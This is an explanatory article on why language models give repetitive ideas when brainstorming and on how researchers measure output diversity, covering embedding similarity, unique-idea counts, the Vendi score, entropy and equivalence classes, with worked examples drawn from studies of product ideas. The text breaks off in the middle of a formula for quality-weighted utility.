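# Why language models give similar ideas when asked for many, and how the diversity of their output is measured

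## How a language model produces a list of ideas

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most people encounter one as a chat assistant, and a common use is brainstorming product ideas, story plots, research questions or names. The model produces ideas in seconds, and most of them read well. But they resemble one another, both within a single long list and between the lists that different people get from the same request.

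In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for new physical products to sell to American college students for less than about $50. They tried 35 versions of the request, usually collecting 100 ideas per conversation. When they compared about 1,200 of the ideas pair by pair, a collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker each appeared 30 times, and a bedside caddy appeared 25 times. Together, these three products made up about 7% of the sample.

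Repetition matters because a firm that brainstorms usually develops only the best idea. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, argued that most organisations would prefer 99 bad ideas and one outstanding idea to 100 merely good ones. They treated each idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality, so the expected quality of the best idea rises with the number of draws and with the distribution's mean and variance. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 independent draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10 about 1.5. If a list of 100 ideas is really ten products, each worded ten ways, its best idea will on average be close to the lower figure.

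That argument concerns variance in quality, and variety of content is only a proxy for it. Meincke and colleagues connect the two by comparing brainstorming to prospecting for gold in rugged country, where someone who digs many holes in one valley learns little about the next. They concede that variety is easy to get by sacrificing quality (their example is a pill that makes students healthy, good-looking and smart), and that nobody had yet shown that more diverse lists contain a better best idea. A narrow set can still do well if its average quality is high enough. On the same college-product task, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) found in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* that AI ideas were less diverse than human ones but seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth by customers' intent to buy.

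### One token at a time

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, then appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In their basic prompt, Meincke and colleagues asked for 100 paragraphs of 40 to 80 words. Hamilton (2024) assumed 1.3 tokens per English word in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*. At that rate, a full answer takes between 5,200 and 10,400 draws.

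A setting named temperature controls how adventurous the draws are. If s(v) is the score of token v and T the temperature, then

p(v) = exp(s(v)/T) / Σ exp(s(w)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens w. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities apply unchanged. Suppose that after the word "Collapsible" the model gives "laundry" a probability of 0.6, "water" 0.3 and "desk" 0.1 (invented figures). At T = 0.7, the value Meincke and colleagues used, these become 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. At T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and as T approaches zero "laundry" wins every time. Temperature sharpens or flattens the odds but never changes which token leads. It also acts on tokens and knows nothing of ideas: "laundry hamper" and "laundry basket" are different draws and more or less the same product.

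### Where the probabilities come from

Developers set the model's parameters, its internal numbers, in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the parameters so that the model gives high probability to each next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model imitates documents, so it may well continue a question with more questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Hamilton describes the two steps OpenAI took with its early instruction-following models. OpenAI first trained the model on example exchanges so that it would answer instructions. It then trained a separate reward model to identify the preferred answer among competing ones, and used that reward model to reinforce the language model's better outputs. This second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

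Both stages of training pool many people into one set of probabilities, and Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) attribute the similarity of models' ideas to this pooling in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. In their example, a birdwatcher asked for fitness ideas proposes a hiking app that plans routes around migration seasons. A hundred people would each start from their own particular background in this way. A model has learned from birdwatchers too, but their habits are blended with everyone else's in one distribution, and post-training blends further by averaging the preferences of many raters. Raters may also favour familiar text among equally good answers, a tendency known as typicality bias. This account is plausible, but Deng and colleagues varied only the prompts they gave to finished models, so their experiments cannot show which stage of training causes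 the similarity.

### Mode collapse and model collapse

This concentration of output on a few answers, when many others would be as good, is usually called mode collapse. A mode is a peak in a distribution. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, a kind of image model in which a generator turns random numbers into pictures while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The distribution of real pictures has many peaks, and *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the name refers to a generator producing samples from only a few of them. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by turning every random input into the single most convincing picture. According to Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, with several images sharing a colour scheme or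 showing the same dog from different sides. The ideas in lists of dorm-room storage products resemble each other in a somewhat similar way.

In 2022, people experimenting with OpenAI's text-davinci-002 borrowed the term "mode collapse". The model answered odd questions, such as whether bugs are real, in almost the same words every time, and it chose 97 unusually often when asked for a random number between 0 and 100. The base model, davinci, gave far more varied answers. Many people blamed RLHF before learning that OpenAI had apparently trained text-davinci-002 another way.

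Hamilton brought the term into the academic literature. He collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, using prompts that specified traits of the supposed author, such as education, ethnicity and gender. The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, repeatedly used the character names Amara, Rachel and Mary, whoever the author was meant to be. Hamilton suspected that too much post-training was the cause, though comparing three finished models can only suggest this, not establish it.

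Model collapse sounds similar to the repetition in GPT-4's laundry hampers, but that repetition arose within a single model, while model collapse develops over successive generations of models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on text that its predecessor had written, then trained the next one on that model's text, and so on. In this process rare material disappears first, and in the late stage the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variance. The damage was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that model collapse happens as training changes a model's parameters, whereas a fixed model's output can be repetitive or varied without further training.

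Researchers use the term "model collapse" inconsistently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, manually reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, one of which other researchers sometimes call "mode collapse". They consider the catastrophic versions avoidable, since many of those results assume that developers delete all earlier data after every round, and they would rather see attention go to the loss of diversity already under way. EleutherAI's *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* uses "model collapse" in its title to mean reduced variety after post-training, with ChatGPT's small stock of jokes as the example.

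### How the fifth idea depends on the first four

Take a prompt that requests a list of student products, and suppose the model has already written four: a laundry hamper, a smoothie maker, a bedside caddy and a drying rack. Call the prompt c and the ideas y₁ to y₄. The fifth idea is then a draw from

p(y₅ | c, y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄),

the probability of each possible fifth idea given the prompt and everything on the list so far. Since an idea is a string of tokens, this probability is itself a product: the probability of the idea's first token given c and y₁ to y₄, times the probability of its second token given all of that and the first token, and so on to the end of the paragraph.

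After the model produces "5.", its input contains the prompt plus four names and descriptions, most of them about saving space in a small room. "Foldable" has a high probability, and the model draws it. The word then becomes part of the input, just like the prompt, making "desk" and "stool" more likely and "Spanish" (as in Spanish flashcards) much less likely. The model draws "desk" and writes a description that copies the earlier ones in length and tone. In a plain list, the model does not go back and change the earlier drying rack idea, even though the foldable desk has given the list too many space-saving ideas.

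The ideas already in a list affect the next one in two ways. They make exact repeats less likely, because a list rarely names the same item twice. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) counts this as the main advantage of writing alternatives in a single response, since the model tends to produce distinct ones when the earlier ones are in its context. But the earlier ideas also set a pattern. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a fitness list opens with a smart device for tracking progress, and many of the later ideas combine sensors with feedback or analytics. Psychologists call this effect "fixation" when it occurs in people.

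The model generates the first idea on the list from the prompt alone, so every conversation that starts from the same prompt draws its first idea from the same distribution. This fits Meincke and colleagues' observation about their hampers and smoothie makers that the most common ideas often came early in an answer. They suspected that the probabilities are more concentrated there than later in the answer.

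### Three ways of asking for many ideas

Besides using a list prompt, a user can get a set of ideas through repeated sampling, which means requesting a single idea many times, each time in a fresh session (a new conversation with nothing carried over). In turn-by-turn prompting, the user stays in one session and asks for one more idea at a time. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compares these three methods, calling them enumeration, parallel sampling and iterative sampling, respectively.

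| Way of asking | What the fifth idea depends on | Calls to the model for n ideas |
|---|---|---|
| List prompt | The prompt and the first four ideas | One |
| Repeated sampling | The prompt alone | n, which can run at the same time |
| Turn-by-turn prompting | The prompt, the first four ideas and the follow-up requests | n, one after another |

These methods can also be combined. Meincke and colleagues generated about 1,200 ideas in a single session by requesting 30 at a time and keeping all the earlier batches in the model's context.

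Repeated sampling produces different ideas only to the extent that the model gives them similar probabilities. If the model has a 60% chance of suggesting the hamper, about six in ten new sessions will return it, however many other good products there are. In the other two methods, the model can use the earlier answers to guide the next one.

Troshin and colleagues measured how much this helps on school mathematics problems, using five models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Each problem has one right answer but several ways to reach it, and they measured what share of the arithmetic steps in a set of solutions were distinct. The share was 31% to 48% under repeated sampling, depending on the model, 56% to 65% with a list prompt, and 56% to 80% with turn-by-turn prompting. The list-prompt figures may be inflated, because those answers held fewer usable solutions (two to four on average, against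 four to five), and a smaller set has less room for repeats. Turn-by-turn prompting mostly avoids this problem, but it lowered the largest model's average accuracy from 94% to 73%. The experiment does not show how far these results carry over to product ideas, which have no answer key.

### Variety within a session and across sessions

Within-session diversity is how much the ideas of one session differ from each other. Across-session diversity is how much the ideas of separate sessions differ. One can be high while the other is low, as in this invented example:

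| Session A | Session B | Within-session | Across-session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry hamper, smoothie maker, flashcards, bike lock | The same four products | High | Low |
| Four kinds of desk lamp | Four kinds of snack box | Low | High |

The user in the top row sees a varied list and has no reason to complain. Only someone who compares many users' lists would notice that the lists are all the same.

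Deng and colleagues found a real case close to the top row. They had 99 people and 99 sessions of OpenAI's GPT-4o each produce ten ideas for fitness products, turn by turn. They then sorted the ideas by area of fitness, psychological need and product form, using 28 categories in all. Within a session, each additional idea covered an average of 1.020 new categories for people and 1.023 for the model, out of a possible 3, so the rates were nearly equal and both low. People and the model differed much more when only the first idea from each person or session was counted. In random groups of ten, people's first ideas covered 14.3 categories on average and the model's covered 8.7. First ideas from a newer model, gpt-5.6-sol, covered only 4.2, where ten identical ideas would have covered 3.

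Terwiesch and colleagues report the opposite trend on the college-product task, with more recent models giving more diverse ideas than older ones, although still less diverse than people's. They measured distance in meaning between the ideas in a set, whereas Deng and colleagues counted categories among the opening ideas of separate sessions. The two studies also used different products and models, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the measures.

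## Measuring diversity by the distance between ideas

Comparing every pair in a list of 100 ideas takes 4,950 comparisons, which is impractical by hand. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, collected five data sets totaling 1,368 ideas from their students. They calculated that having three judges compare each pair, at 15 seconds a judgment, would take 2,500 hours, so they instead had judges sort lists of about 80 ideas into groups of similar ones.

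Studies of language models usually use software to compare ideas. The software converts each idea into numbers, calculates a similarity score for every pair and combines the scores into one figure. The choices made at each step can change which of two models looks more varied.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate neural network, the embedding model, produces the list and is trained to give similar lists to texts with related meanings. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, which Meincke and colleagues used, turns a text of any length into 512 numbers. These numbers are coordinates, so each idea becomes an arrow in a 512-dimensional space.

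Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows. For embeddings x and y,

s(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where x · y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖x‖ is the length of the arrow x. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Negative scores are possible but rare in practice.

Meincke and colleagues give six example pairs from their student products, with short comments:

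| Pair | Cosine similarity | Their comment, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Heated mug, desk lamp | 0.36 | Different ideas, similar text structure |
| Wristband charger, storage belt | 0.55 | Not too similar, but a fairly high score |
| Light-up highlighters, desk lamp | 0.59 | Similar goal |
| Hand-crank charger, binder with a power bank | 0.69 | Very similar problem |
| Gel seat cushion, memory-foam seat cushion | 0.74 | Almost identical |
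| Sewing kit, clothing repair kit | 0.82 | Identical |

The two kits, the mug and the lamp make a small set of ideas for trying out each measure. The table above gives the similarities for two of the six pairs, and the other four are set at 0.30 for illustration.

| | Sewing kit | Repair kit | Mug | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewing kit | 1 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Repair kit | 0.82 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
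| Mug | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Lamp | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 1 |

### The average over all pairs

The simplest summary is the mean similarity of all pairs. If s_ij is the similarity of ideas i and j, and the set has n ideas, the mean is

s̄ = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ s_ij, summed over all pairs with i < j.

For the four products, s̄ is (0.82 + 0.36 + 4 × 0.30) / 6, or 0.40. Some studies report the complement, 1 − s̄, which is 0.60 here, so that a higher figure means more diversity.

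Mean similarity has the advantage of not depending on the size of the set, since a random half of a list has, on average, the same mean as the whole. But the mean can hide a cluster of similar ideas. The set with two sewing kits has the same mean as a set of four ideas with a similarity of 0.40 between every pair, although no idea in the second set is close to being a repeat.

Terwiesch and colleagues therefore add two other summaries. One is the similarity of each idea to the centroid, the average embedding of all the other ideas, which comes to 0.52 for the four products. The other is the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the ideas with the smallest total length, where the length of a link is 1 − s_ij. For the four products the links have lengths 0.18, 0.64 and 0.70, with a mean of 0.51. Each link would have length 0.60 for the evenly spaced set, so the mean link length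 reflects the similarity of the two kits, while the centroid score is nearly the same for both sets.

None of these formulas accounts for which session an idea came from. Meincke and colleagues averaged over the 100 ideas in each session and then over ten sessions, which measures diversity within a session. To compare models, Terwiesch and colleagues drew 100 ideas at random from 20 batches of 100, so only about one pair in twenty came from the same batch. If each batch was a separate session, their figures mostly measure diversity across sessions. Measuring the two kinds separately requires one average over pairs from the same session and another over pairs from different sessions.

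### How much the wording counts

Two people can express the same idea in different words, and the wording affects the embeddings. In an example from Deng and colleagues, one person suggested eating more fruit and vegetables every day, and another suggested eating plenty of fruit every day, naming apples, oranges, bananas and cherries. The similarity between the two embeddings was only 0.37. Two ideas from a model, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions include sensors, tracking and a companion app. If people vary their wording more than a model does, an embedding measure will make their ideas look more diverse than they are.

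Terwiesch and colleagues tested the size of this effect on 400 college-product ideas, half from students and half from GPT-4. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every idea as an impersonal product listing, within five words of the original length and without new features. Before the rewriting, the mean similarity of GPT-4's ideas from a plain prompt was 0.193 higher than that of the students' ideas. Afterwards the gap was 0.154, or 80% of the original. For ideas that GPT-4 wrote after seeing six good examples, 90% of the gap remained. Adjusting for word count as well made little difference (the plain-prompt gap fell to 0.149).

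Style accounts for perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the gap on this task and with this embedding model. The test does not settle the kettlebell case, because rewriting leaves the sensors and the app in the description. Whether the kettlebell and the jump rope are one idea or two depends on the purpose. A firm choosing what to manufacture would count them separately, while one looking for fresh concepts might reasonably count "exercise equipment with an app" once.

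Deng and colleagues applied several measures to the same ideas. They drew 100 random groups of ten people and 100 of ten GPT-4o sessions, with 100 ideas in each group. For each measure, they divided the gap between people and model by the standard deviation of the group scores. Measured this way, the gap was 16.4 for similarity to the centroid and 5.0 to 6.8 for three measures that count categories of meaning. The centroid measure therefore makes the gap 2.4 to 3.3 times as large.

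Part of that ratio may reflect how little the centroid scores vary from group to group. The model's scores had a standard deviation of just 0.12 on a scale of 100, and when a measure varies that little, even a modest gap amounts to many standard deviations. Deng and colleagues say that the comparison does not establish an inflation factor.

### Counting unique ideas

A different approach is to decide which ideas are repeats and count the rest. Meincke and colleagues go through a list in order and find, for each idea, its similarity to the closest earlier one:

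m_i = the largest s_ij over all j < i.

An idea is unique if m_i is below a threshold, which they set at 0.8 after some testing. The first idea always counts as unique. In the example, the repair kit repeats the sewing kit, so three of the four ideas are unique. All four would be unique at a threshold of 0.85, but only two at 0.35, because the lamp would also count as a repeat of the mug.

The choice of threshold also matters in real lists. The gel and foam seat cushions, which Meincke and colleagues call almost identical, score 0.74, below the 0.8 threshold, so they count as two ideas. The researchers also warn that a different embedding model could give very different similarities, so a threshold of 0.8 has no fixed meaning outside the Universal Sentence Encoder.

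Another difficulty is that a chain of similar pairs can link ideas that are clearly different. In Kornish and Ulrich's data, a series of near-identical pairs connected a combined backpack and umbrella to a hands-free coffee sleeve. If idea A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C, Deng and colleagues count all three as one idea. Kornish and Ulrich merge ideas only if they all match each other, so they would count two. Comparing each idea with the ones before it gives one idea if the order is A, B, C and two if it is A, C, B.

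The share of unique ideas also falls as a set grows, because each new idea has more earlier ideas that it might match. Deng and colleagues found that 86% of GPT-4o's fitness ideas were unique in groups of 100, but only 48% in the full set of 990. This measure therefore can't be used to compare sets of different sizes.

In the groups of 100, the standardised gap between people and GPT-4o was 4.6 on this measure, which is smaller than on any of the category measures. So embedding measures do not always enlarge the gap. But the people's ideas were already 99% unique, and the measure stops at 100%, which limited how far ahead they could score.

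Two embedding measures can disagree about which model is more diverse. Over the full sets, Deng and colleagues found a smaller share of unique ideas for gpt-5.6-sol (37%) than for GPT-4o (48%). But gpt-5.6-sol had the higher diversity score based on similarity to the centroid (7.6, against 6.9 for GPT-4o). The unique shares were computed with the Universal Sentence Encoder and the centroid scores with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, so the formula, the embedding model or both could have caused the disagreement.

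The closest-predecessor scores are also useful without a threshold. Meincke and colleagues plot them along the list to show how quickly new ideas run out for a given prompt. They smooth the curve by replacing each score with the average of that score and the previous smoothed value. The curve depends on the order of the ideas. If the four products come in the order mug, lamp, sewing kit, repair kit, the raw scores from the second idea on are 0.36, 0.30 and 0.82, and the smoothed ones are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.58. If the kits come first, the smoothed scores fall from 0.82 to 0.56 and then 0.46.

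The curve also tends to rise because later ideas have more predecessors, so an upward slope does not necessarily mean that the model is becoming more repetitive. A fair comparison of two prompts uses the same position in the list for both.

### How many ideas could a prompt ever yield?

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, throwing them back and noting how often marked fish turn up in later catches. Kornish and Ulrich applied this method, known as mark and recapture, to ideas. The more often a process repeats ideas, the smaller the pool of ideas it is probably drawing on.

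Suppose that a prompt can yield T different ideas, all equally likely. The chance that a particular idea has not come up in n independent draws is (1 − 1/T)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−n/T). This is also the chance that the next draw is new. Adding up these chances over N draws gives the expected number of unique ideas:

u = T × (1 − e^(−N/T)).

Kornish and Ulrich write the equation with a in place of 1/T. Since N and u are known, a computer can solve for T. The four products, with N = 4 and u = 3, give T ≈ 6.6. A single repeat is very weak evidence, and with no repeats the estimate would be infinite.

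Meincke and colleagues applied the equation to sessions of about 1,200 ideas. With their basic prompt, 13.8% of the ideas were repeats, and they estimated a stock of about 3,700. (According to the main text of their paper, the count u goes up with every repeat. The code in the appendix subtracts the repeats from N before solving, so the equation does receive the number of unique ideas.)

Kornish and Ulrich had estimated the stock for students on essentially the same task. When at least 70% of judges had to agree that two ideas were identical, 271 of the 290 ideas from one class were unique, which gives a stock of about 2,100 (95% confidence interval 1,333 to 3,333). When agreement from half the judges was enough, 252 were unique, and the same equation gives about 1,000.

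One study used human judges to identify repeated ideas, and the other used a cosine threshold. The estimate is very sensitive to this choice, so the two studies don't show that GPT-4 can come up with more ideas than the students could.

The assumption that all ideas are equally likely is also doubtful for language models. Kornish and Ulrich replaced it with the frequencies they observed among their students, and their estimates rose by only 4% to 10%. The frequencies of GPT-4's ideas are far less even. If 3,700 ideas were equally likely, a given product would appear about once in every three samples of 1,200 ideas, but the collapsible laundry hamper appeared 30 times in one sample of that size.

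When some ideas are more likely than others, they repeat more often, which makes the stock look smaller than it is. The estimate also grows with the sample as rarer ideas appear, although a sound estimate of a fixed stock should not. The GPT-4o figures from Deng and colleagues fit this pattern. With 86% of ideas unique in groups of 100, the equation gives a stock of about 330. With 48% unique in the set of 990, it gives about 580.

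Draws from one session are also not independent, because a model that can see its earlier ideas may avoid repeating them, which pushes the estimate up. Meincke and colleagues therefore use the figure to compare techniques, and say it cannot give the total number of ideas in a field.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022) proposed the Vendi Score, a measure of diversity that needs no threshold and still accounts for clusters. They borrowed the concept of an effective number from ecology. Here it means the number of equally common, completely distinct ideas that would have the same diversity as the set being measured.

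The calculation starts from the table of similarities, written as a matrix K with ones on the diagonal. Dividing K by n and finding the eigenvalues of the result gives n numbers, λ₁ to λₙ, which are never negative and add up to 1. Each can be thought of as the weight of one independent way in which the ideas vary. The score is the exponential of their entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread:

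Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

If all the ideas are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If every pair of different ideas has a similarity of 0, each eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n.

The eigenvalues for the four products are 0.558, 0.237, 0.160 and 0.045. The largest reflects what all four products have in common, and the second reflects the contrast between the kits and the other two products. The third comes from the difference between the mug and the lamp, and the smallest comes from the slight difference between the two kits. The entropy is 1.10 and the score is about 3.0.

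The match with the count of three unique ideas is a coincidence. If the kits were identical and all other similarities were 0, there would still be three unique ideas, but the Vendi score would be 2.8 because the kits would make up half the set. The evenly spaced set, with a similarity of 0.40 throughout, scores 3.3.

The advantage over mean similarity is clearer in longer lists. Take three invented lists of 100 ideas, with a similarity of 1 between versions of the same product and 0 between different products:

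| List of 100 ideas | 1 − mean similarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 products, 10 versions of each | 0.91 | 10 |
| 20 products, 5 versions of each | 0.96 | 20 |
| 100 different products | 1.00 | 100 |

By the measure in the middle column, a list with only ten distinct products is nearly as diverse as one with a hundred. Friedman and Dieng found the same problem when comparing programs that generate molecules. Mean dissimilarity ranked one program, a hidden Markov model, among the most diverse, while the Vendi score ranked it last. Its Vendi score was low because its output contained clusters of identical or almost identical molecules. Its mean dissimilarity was high because the clusters were very different from one another.

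With embeddings, however, the similarity of unrelated ideas is rarely 0. If every pair among 100 different products had a similarity of 0.30, the Vendi score would be about 45, and at 0.50 it would be about 19. A score computed from cosine similarities is therefore useful for comparing sets of the same size with the same embedding model, but not as a count of distinct products. Friedman and Dieng caution that a similarity function can be so sensitive that every set looks diverse, or so insensitive that none does. They also note that random noise would get a high score, so they recommend using a measure of quality alongside the Vendi score.

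*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the formula to a family of effective numbers with different "orders", which set how much weight common items get compared with rare ones. For the four products, the score is 3.9 at order 0.1 and 1.8 at infinite order, where only the largest eigenvalue counts. The paper recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

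Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, calculate an effective number of answers from their mean similarity. They start from the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If a model chooses among K equally likely answers, that probability is 1/K, and its inverse is K. They then count partial similarity as a partial match and take the inverse of the expected similarity.

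If we treat the four products as the complete stock of ideas and allow the same idea to be drawn twice, the expected similarity is 0.55 and the effective number is 1.8. The ordinary Vendi score for the same table is 3.0, so an effective number means little without its formula.

### Comparing the words themselves

Lexical measures compare words directly, without embeddings. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and n-gram diversity is the number of distinct n-grams in a set divided by the total number. The names of the four products (MiniMend Sewing Kit, QuickFix Clothing Repair Kit, QuickHeat Mug and StudyBuddy Lamp) contain eleven words, ten of them distinct, so they score 0.91 on single words. They score 1, the maximum, on pairs of words because no pair repeats.

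ROUGE-L, first used to evaluate automatic summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between. If that sequence has ℓ words and the texts have a and b words, the balanced version of the score is 2ℓ / (a + b). The names of the two kits share only the word "Kit", so they score 2 / (3 + 4), or 0.29.

Lexical measures take little compute, and it is easy to see where a score comes from. They catch copied sentences and stock phrases well, but they miss synonyms and can count a shared phrase as a shared idea. In the full descriptions, for example, the repair kit shares a run of three words with the sewing kit ("designed for quick") and four with the mug ("ideal for students who"). N-gram diversity also tends to fall as texts get longer, because common words recur.

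The Vendi score accepts any suitable similarity function, including lexical ones. Friedman and Dieng used n-gram overlap to score sets of five image captions. Sets written by five different people averaged 4.88 out of a possible 5, so by this measure the captions in a set were almost completely different from each other, even though they all described the same photograph.

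## Measuring diversity by counting distinct meanings

Other measures group ideas by meaning and count the groups. The result depends much less on wording, but a person or a model has to decide which ideas belong together.

### Fixed categories

Deng and colleagues divided their 28 categories into nine areas of fitness (such as strength or recovery), nine psychological needs (such as convenience or belonging) and ten product forms (such as apps or apparel). They gave every idea one label from each group. For example, a portable dumbbell set for travellers gets "Strength & Muscle", "Convenience & Access" and "Traditional Equipment".

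From these labels they computed three figures for a set of ideas. Total categories is the number of the 28 categories that occur at least once. Combinations is the number of different triples of labels, out of a possible 9 × 9 × 10 = 810. Mean distance is the number of labels on which two ideas differ, averaged over all pairs, with a maximum of 3. They illustrate the figures with two ideas:

| | Area of fitness | Psychological need | Product form |
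|---|---|---|---|
| Idea 1 | Cardio & Endurance | Progress & Mastery | Subscription / Coaching |
| Idea 2 | Strength & Muscle | Progress & Mastery | Smart Equipment |

The pair covers five categories and two combinations, and its distance is 2.

The two suggestions to eat more fruit, which had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, would very likely get the same three labels and so have a distance of 0. The smart kettlebell and the smart jump rope, which had a similarity of 0.71, would probably share a need and a form and differ only in the area of fitness. Their distance would then be 1 out of 3, so they also count as fairly similar by this measure.

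### Classes of equivalent answers

Each topic needs its own set of fixed categories. The alternative is to compare answers with each other and group the equivalent ones.

For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 prompts that have many good answers, such as a request for a riddle or for the best car of 2023. They call two answers different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are therefore equivalent. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to make the same judgment.

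Their software then goes through a model's answers in order. It compares each new answer with one randomly chosen member of every existing class, adds it to the first class that matches, and opens a new class if none does. The score is the number of classes among ten answers from separate sessions, so it measures across-session diversity.

The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the 100 pairs held back for testing, according to the paper's main text (the appendix gives 71%). Its F1 score, which combines the share of claimed matches that are correct with the share of true matches that the classifier finds, was 0.811. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, checked the same classifier on 100 pairs from another collection of prompts and got a higher accuracy, 88%, but a lower F1, 0.735. That can happen when few of the pairs are true matches, because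 pairs correctly labeled as different count toward accuracy but not toward F1.

Errors of this size matter because the procedure makes so many comparisons. Suppose the classifier gets one pair in five wrong, whether or not the two answers match, and its errors are independent. Ten answers that are all different would then be sorted into about 5.5 classes on average, since each new answer has several chances of a false match, while ten identical answers would be sorted into about two. Such errors lower the counts of varied models and raise those of repetitive ones, so the real gap between two models may be wider than the gap in their counts.

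Another test of equivalence uses entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) puts two answers in the same class if each entails the other, then computes the entropy of the classes, called semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure to catch answers that a model has made up. Variety is a warning sign in this setting, because a model that gives many different answers to the same factual question is probably guessing.

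Entailment works less well for ideas. "A foldable desk with a built-in lamp" entails "a foldable desk", but not the reverse, so a strict test separates them. The sewing kit and the clothing repair kit might also land in separate classes if one description mentioned a pair of scissors. Even on questions with short answers, the method only partly matches how a person groups the answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares several clustering methods with one person's clusters. Entailment judged by a large language model, entailment judged by a dedicated model and clustering by embeddings all scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement.

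### Entropy and the effective number

Counting classes ignores how many ideas fall into each one. If 91 of 100 ideas are laundry hampers and the other nine are nine different products, the count is ten, the same as for ten products with ten versions each.

Entropy takes the sizes into account. If p_c is the share of the ideas that fall in class c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c,

and e^H is the effective number of classes. The two kits, the mug and the lamp form classes of 2, 1 and 1, with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Their entropy is 1.04 and their effective number is 2.8, the same as their Vendi score when every similarity is either 1 or 0. The set with 91 hampers has an effective number of only 1.6.

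Entropy can also separate diversity within sessions from diversity between them. For sessions of equal size, the effective number of different sessions is e^H for all the ideas pooled together, divided by the exponential of the average entropy within a session. If two sessions both list a hamper, a smoothie maker, flashcards and a bike lock, the effective number of ideas is 4 in each session and 4 when pooled, so the sessions count as one. If one session lists only desk lamps and the other only snack boxes, and each product is one class, the effective number is 1 in each session and 2 when pooled, so they count as two.

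The effective number can never exceed the number of answers sampled, so ten answers cannot show that a model has fifty good ones. The effective number also depends on how the researchers formed the classes. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) divided entropy by its largest possible value, which gives 0.95 for the four products. They formed their classes with K-means, which splits embeddings into a preset number of clusters, so the faults of embeddings also affect their entropy measure.

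### Coverage of a known answer set

Some questions have a complete list of correct answers, such as the 50 possible answers to a prompt that asks for a US state. Coverage is the share of that list that the model's answers include. Liu and colleagues used 23 questions of this type, including one that asks for a country in North America, and matched answers to the list by exact spelling. This method needs no classifier, but it would not match "USA" to "United States".

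An answer that appears only once counts fully toward coverage. Suppose a model answers the question about states 1,000 times, giving "Ohio" 951 times and each of the other 49 states once. Its coverage is 100%, even though almost every user gets "Ohio".

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, combine coverage with the effective number. They calculate e^H over the valid answers only and divide it by the number of valid answers that exist. The model that favours Ohio has an effective number of 1.5, so it scores 1.5 / 50, or 3%. They report separately how often the model gives a valid answer. The formula assumes that all valid answers are equally desirable, which is reasonable when the model is asked for a random state but doubtful when it is asked to recommend a car.

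### Counting only good answers

Because random noise can score as highly diverse, researchers often build quality into the measure.

Zhang and colleagues do this by imagining a user who reads answers one after another and asks for another with probability p, which they set at 0.8. An answer from a class that the user has already seen is worth nothing. A new answer is worth u_i, its quality from 1 to 10, which they obtain from a reward model. For k answers,

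utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) u_i, summed over the answers that open a new class.

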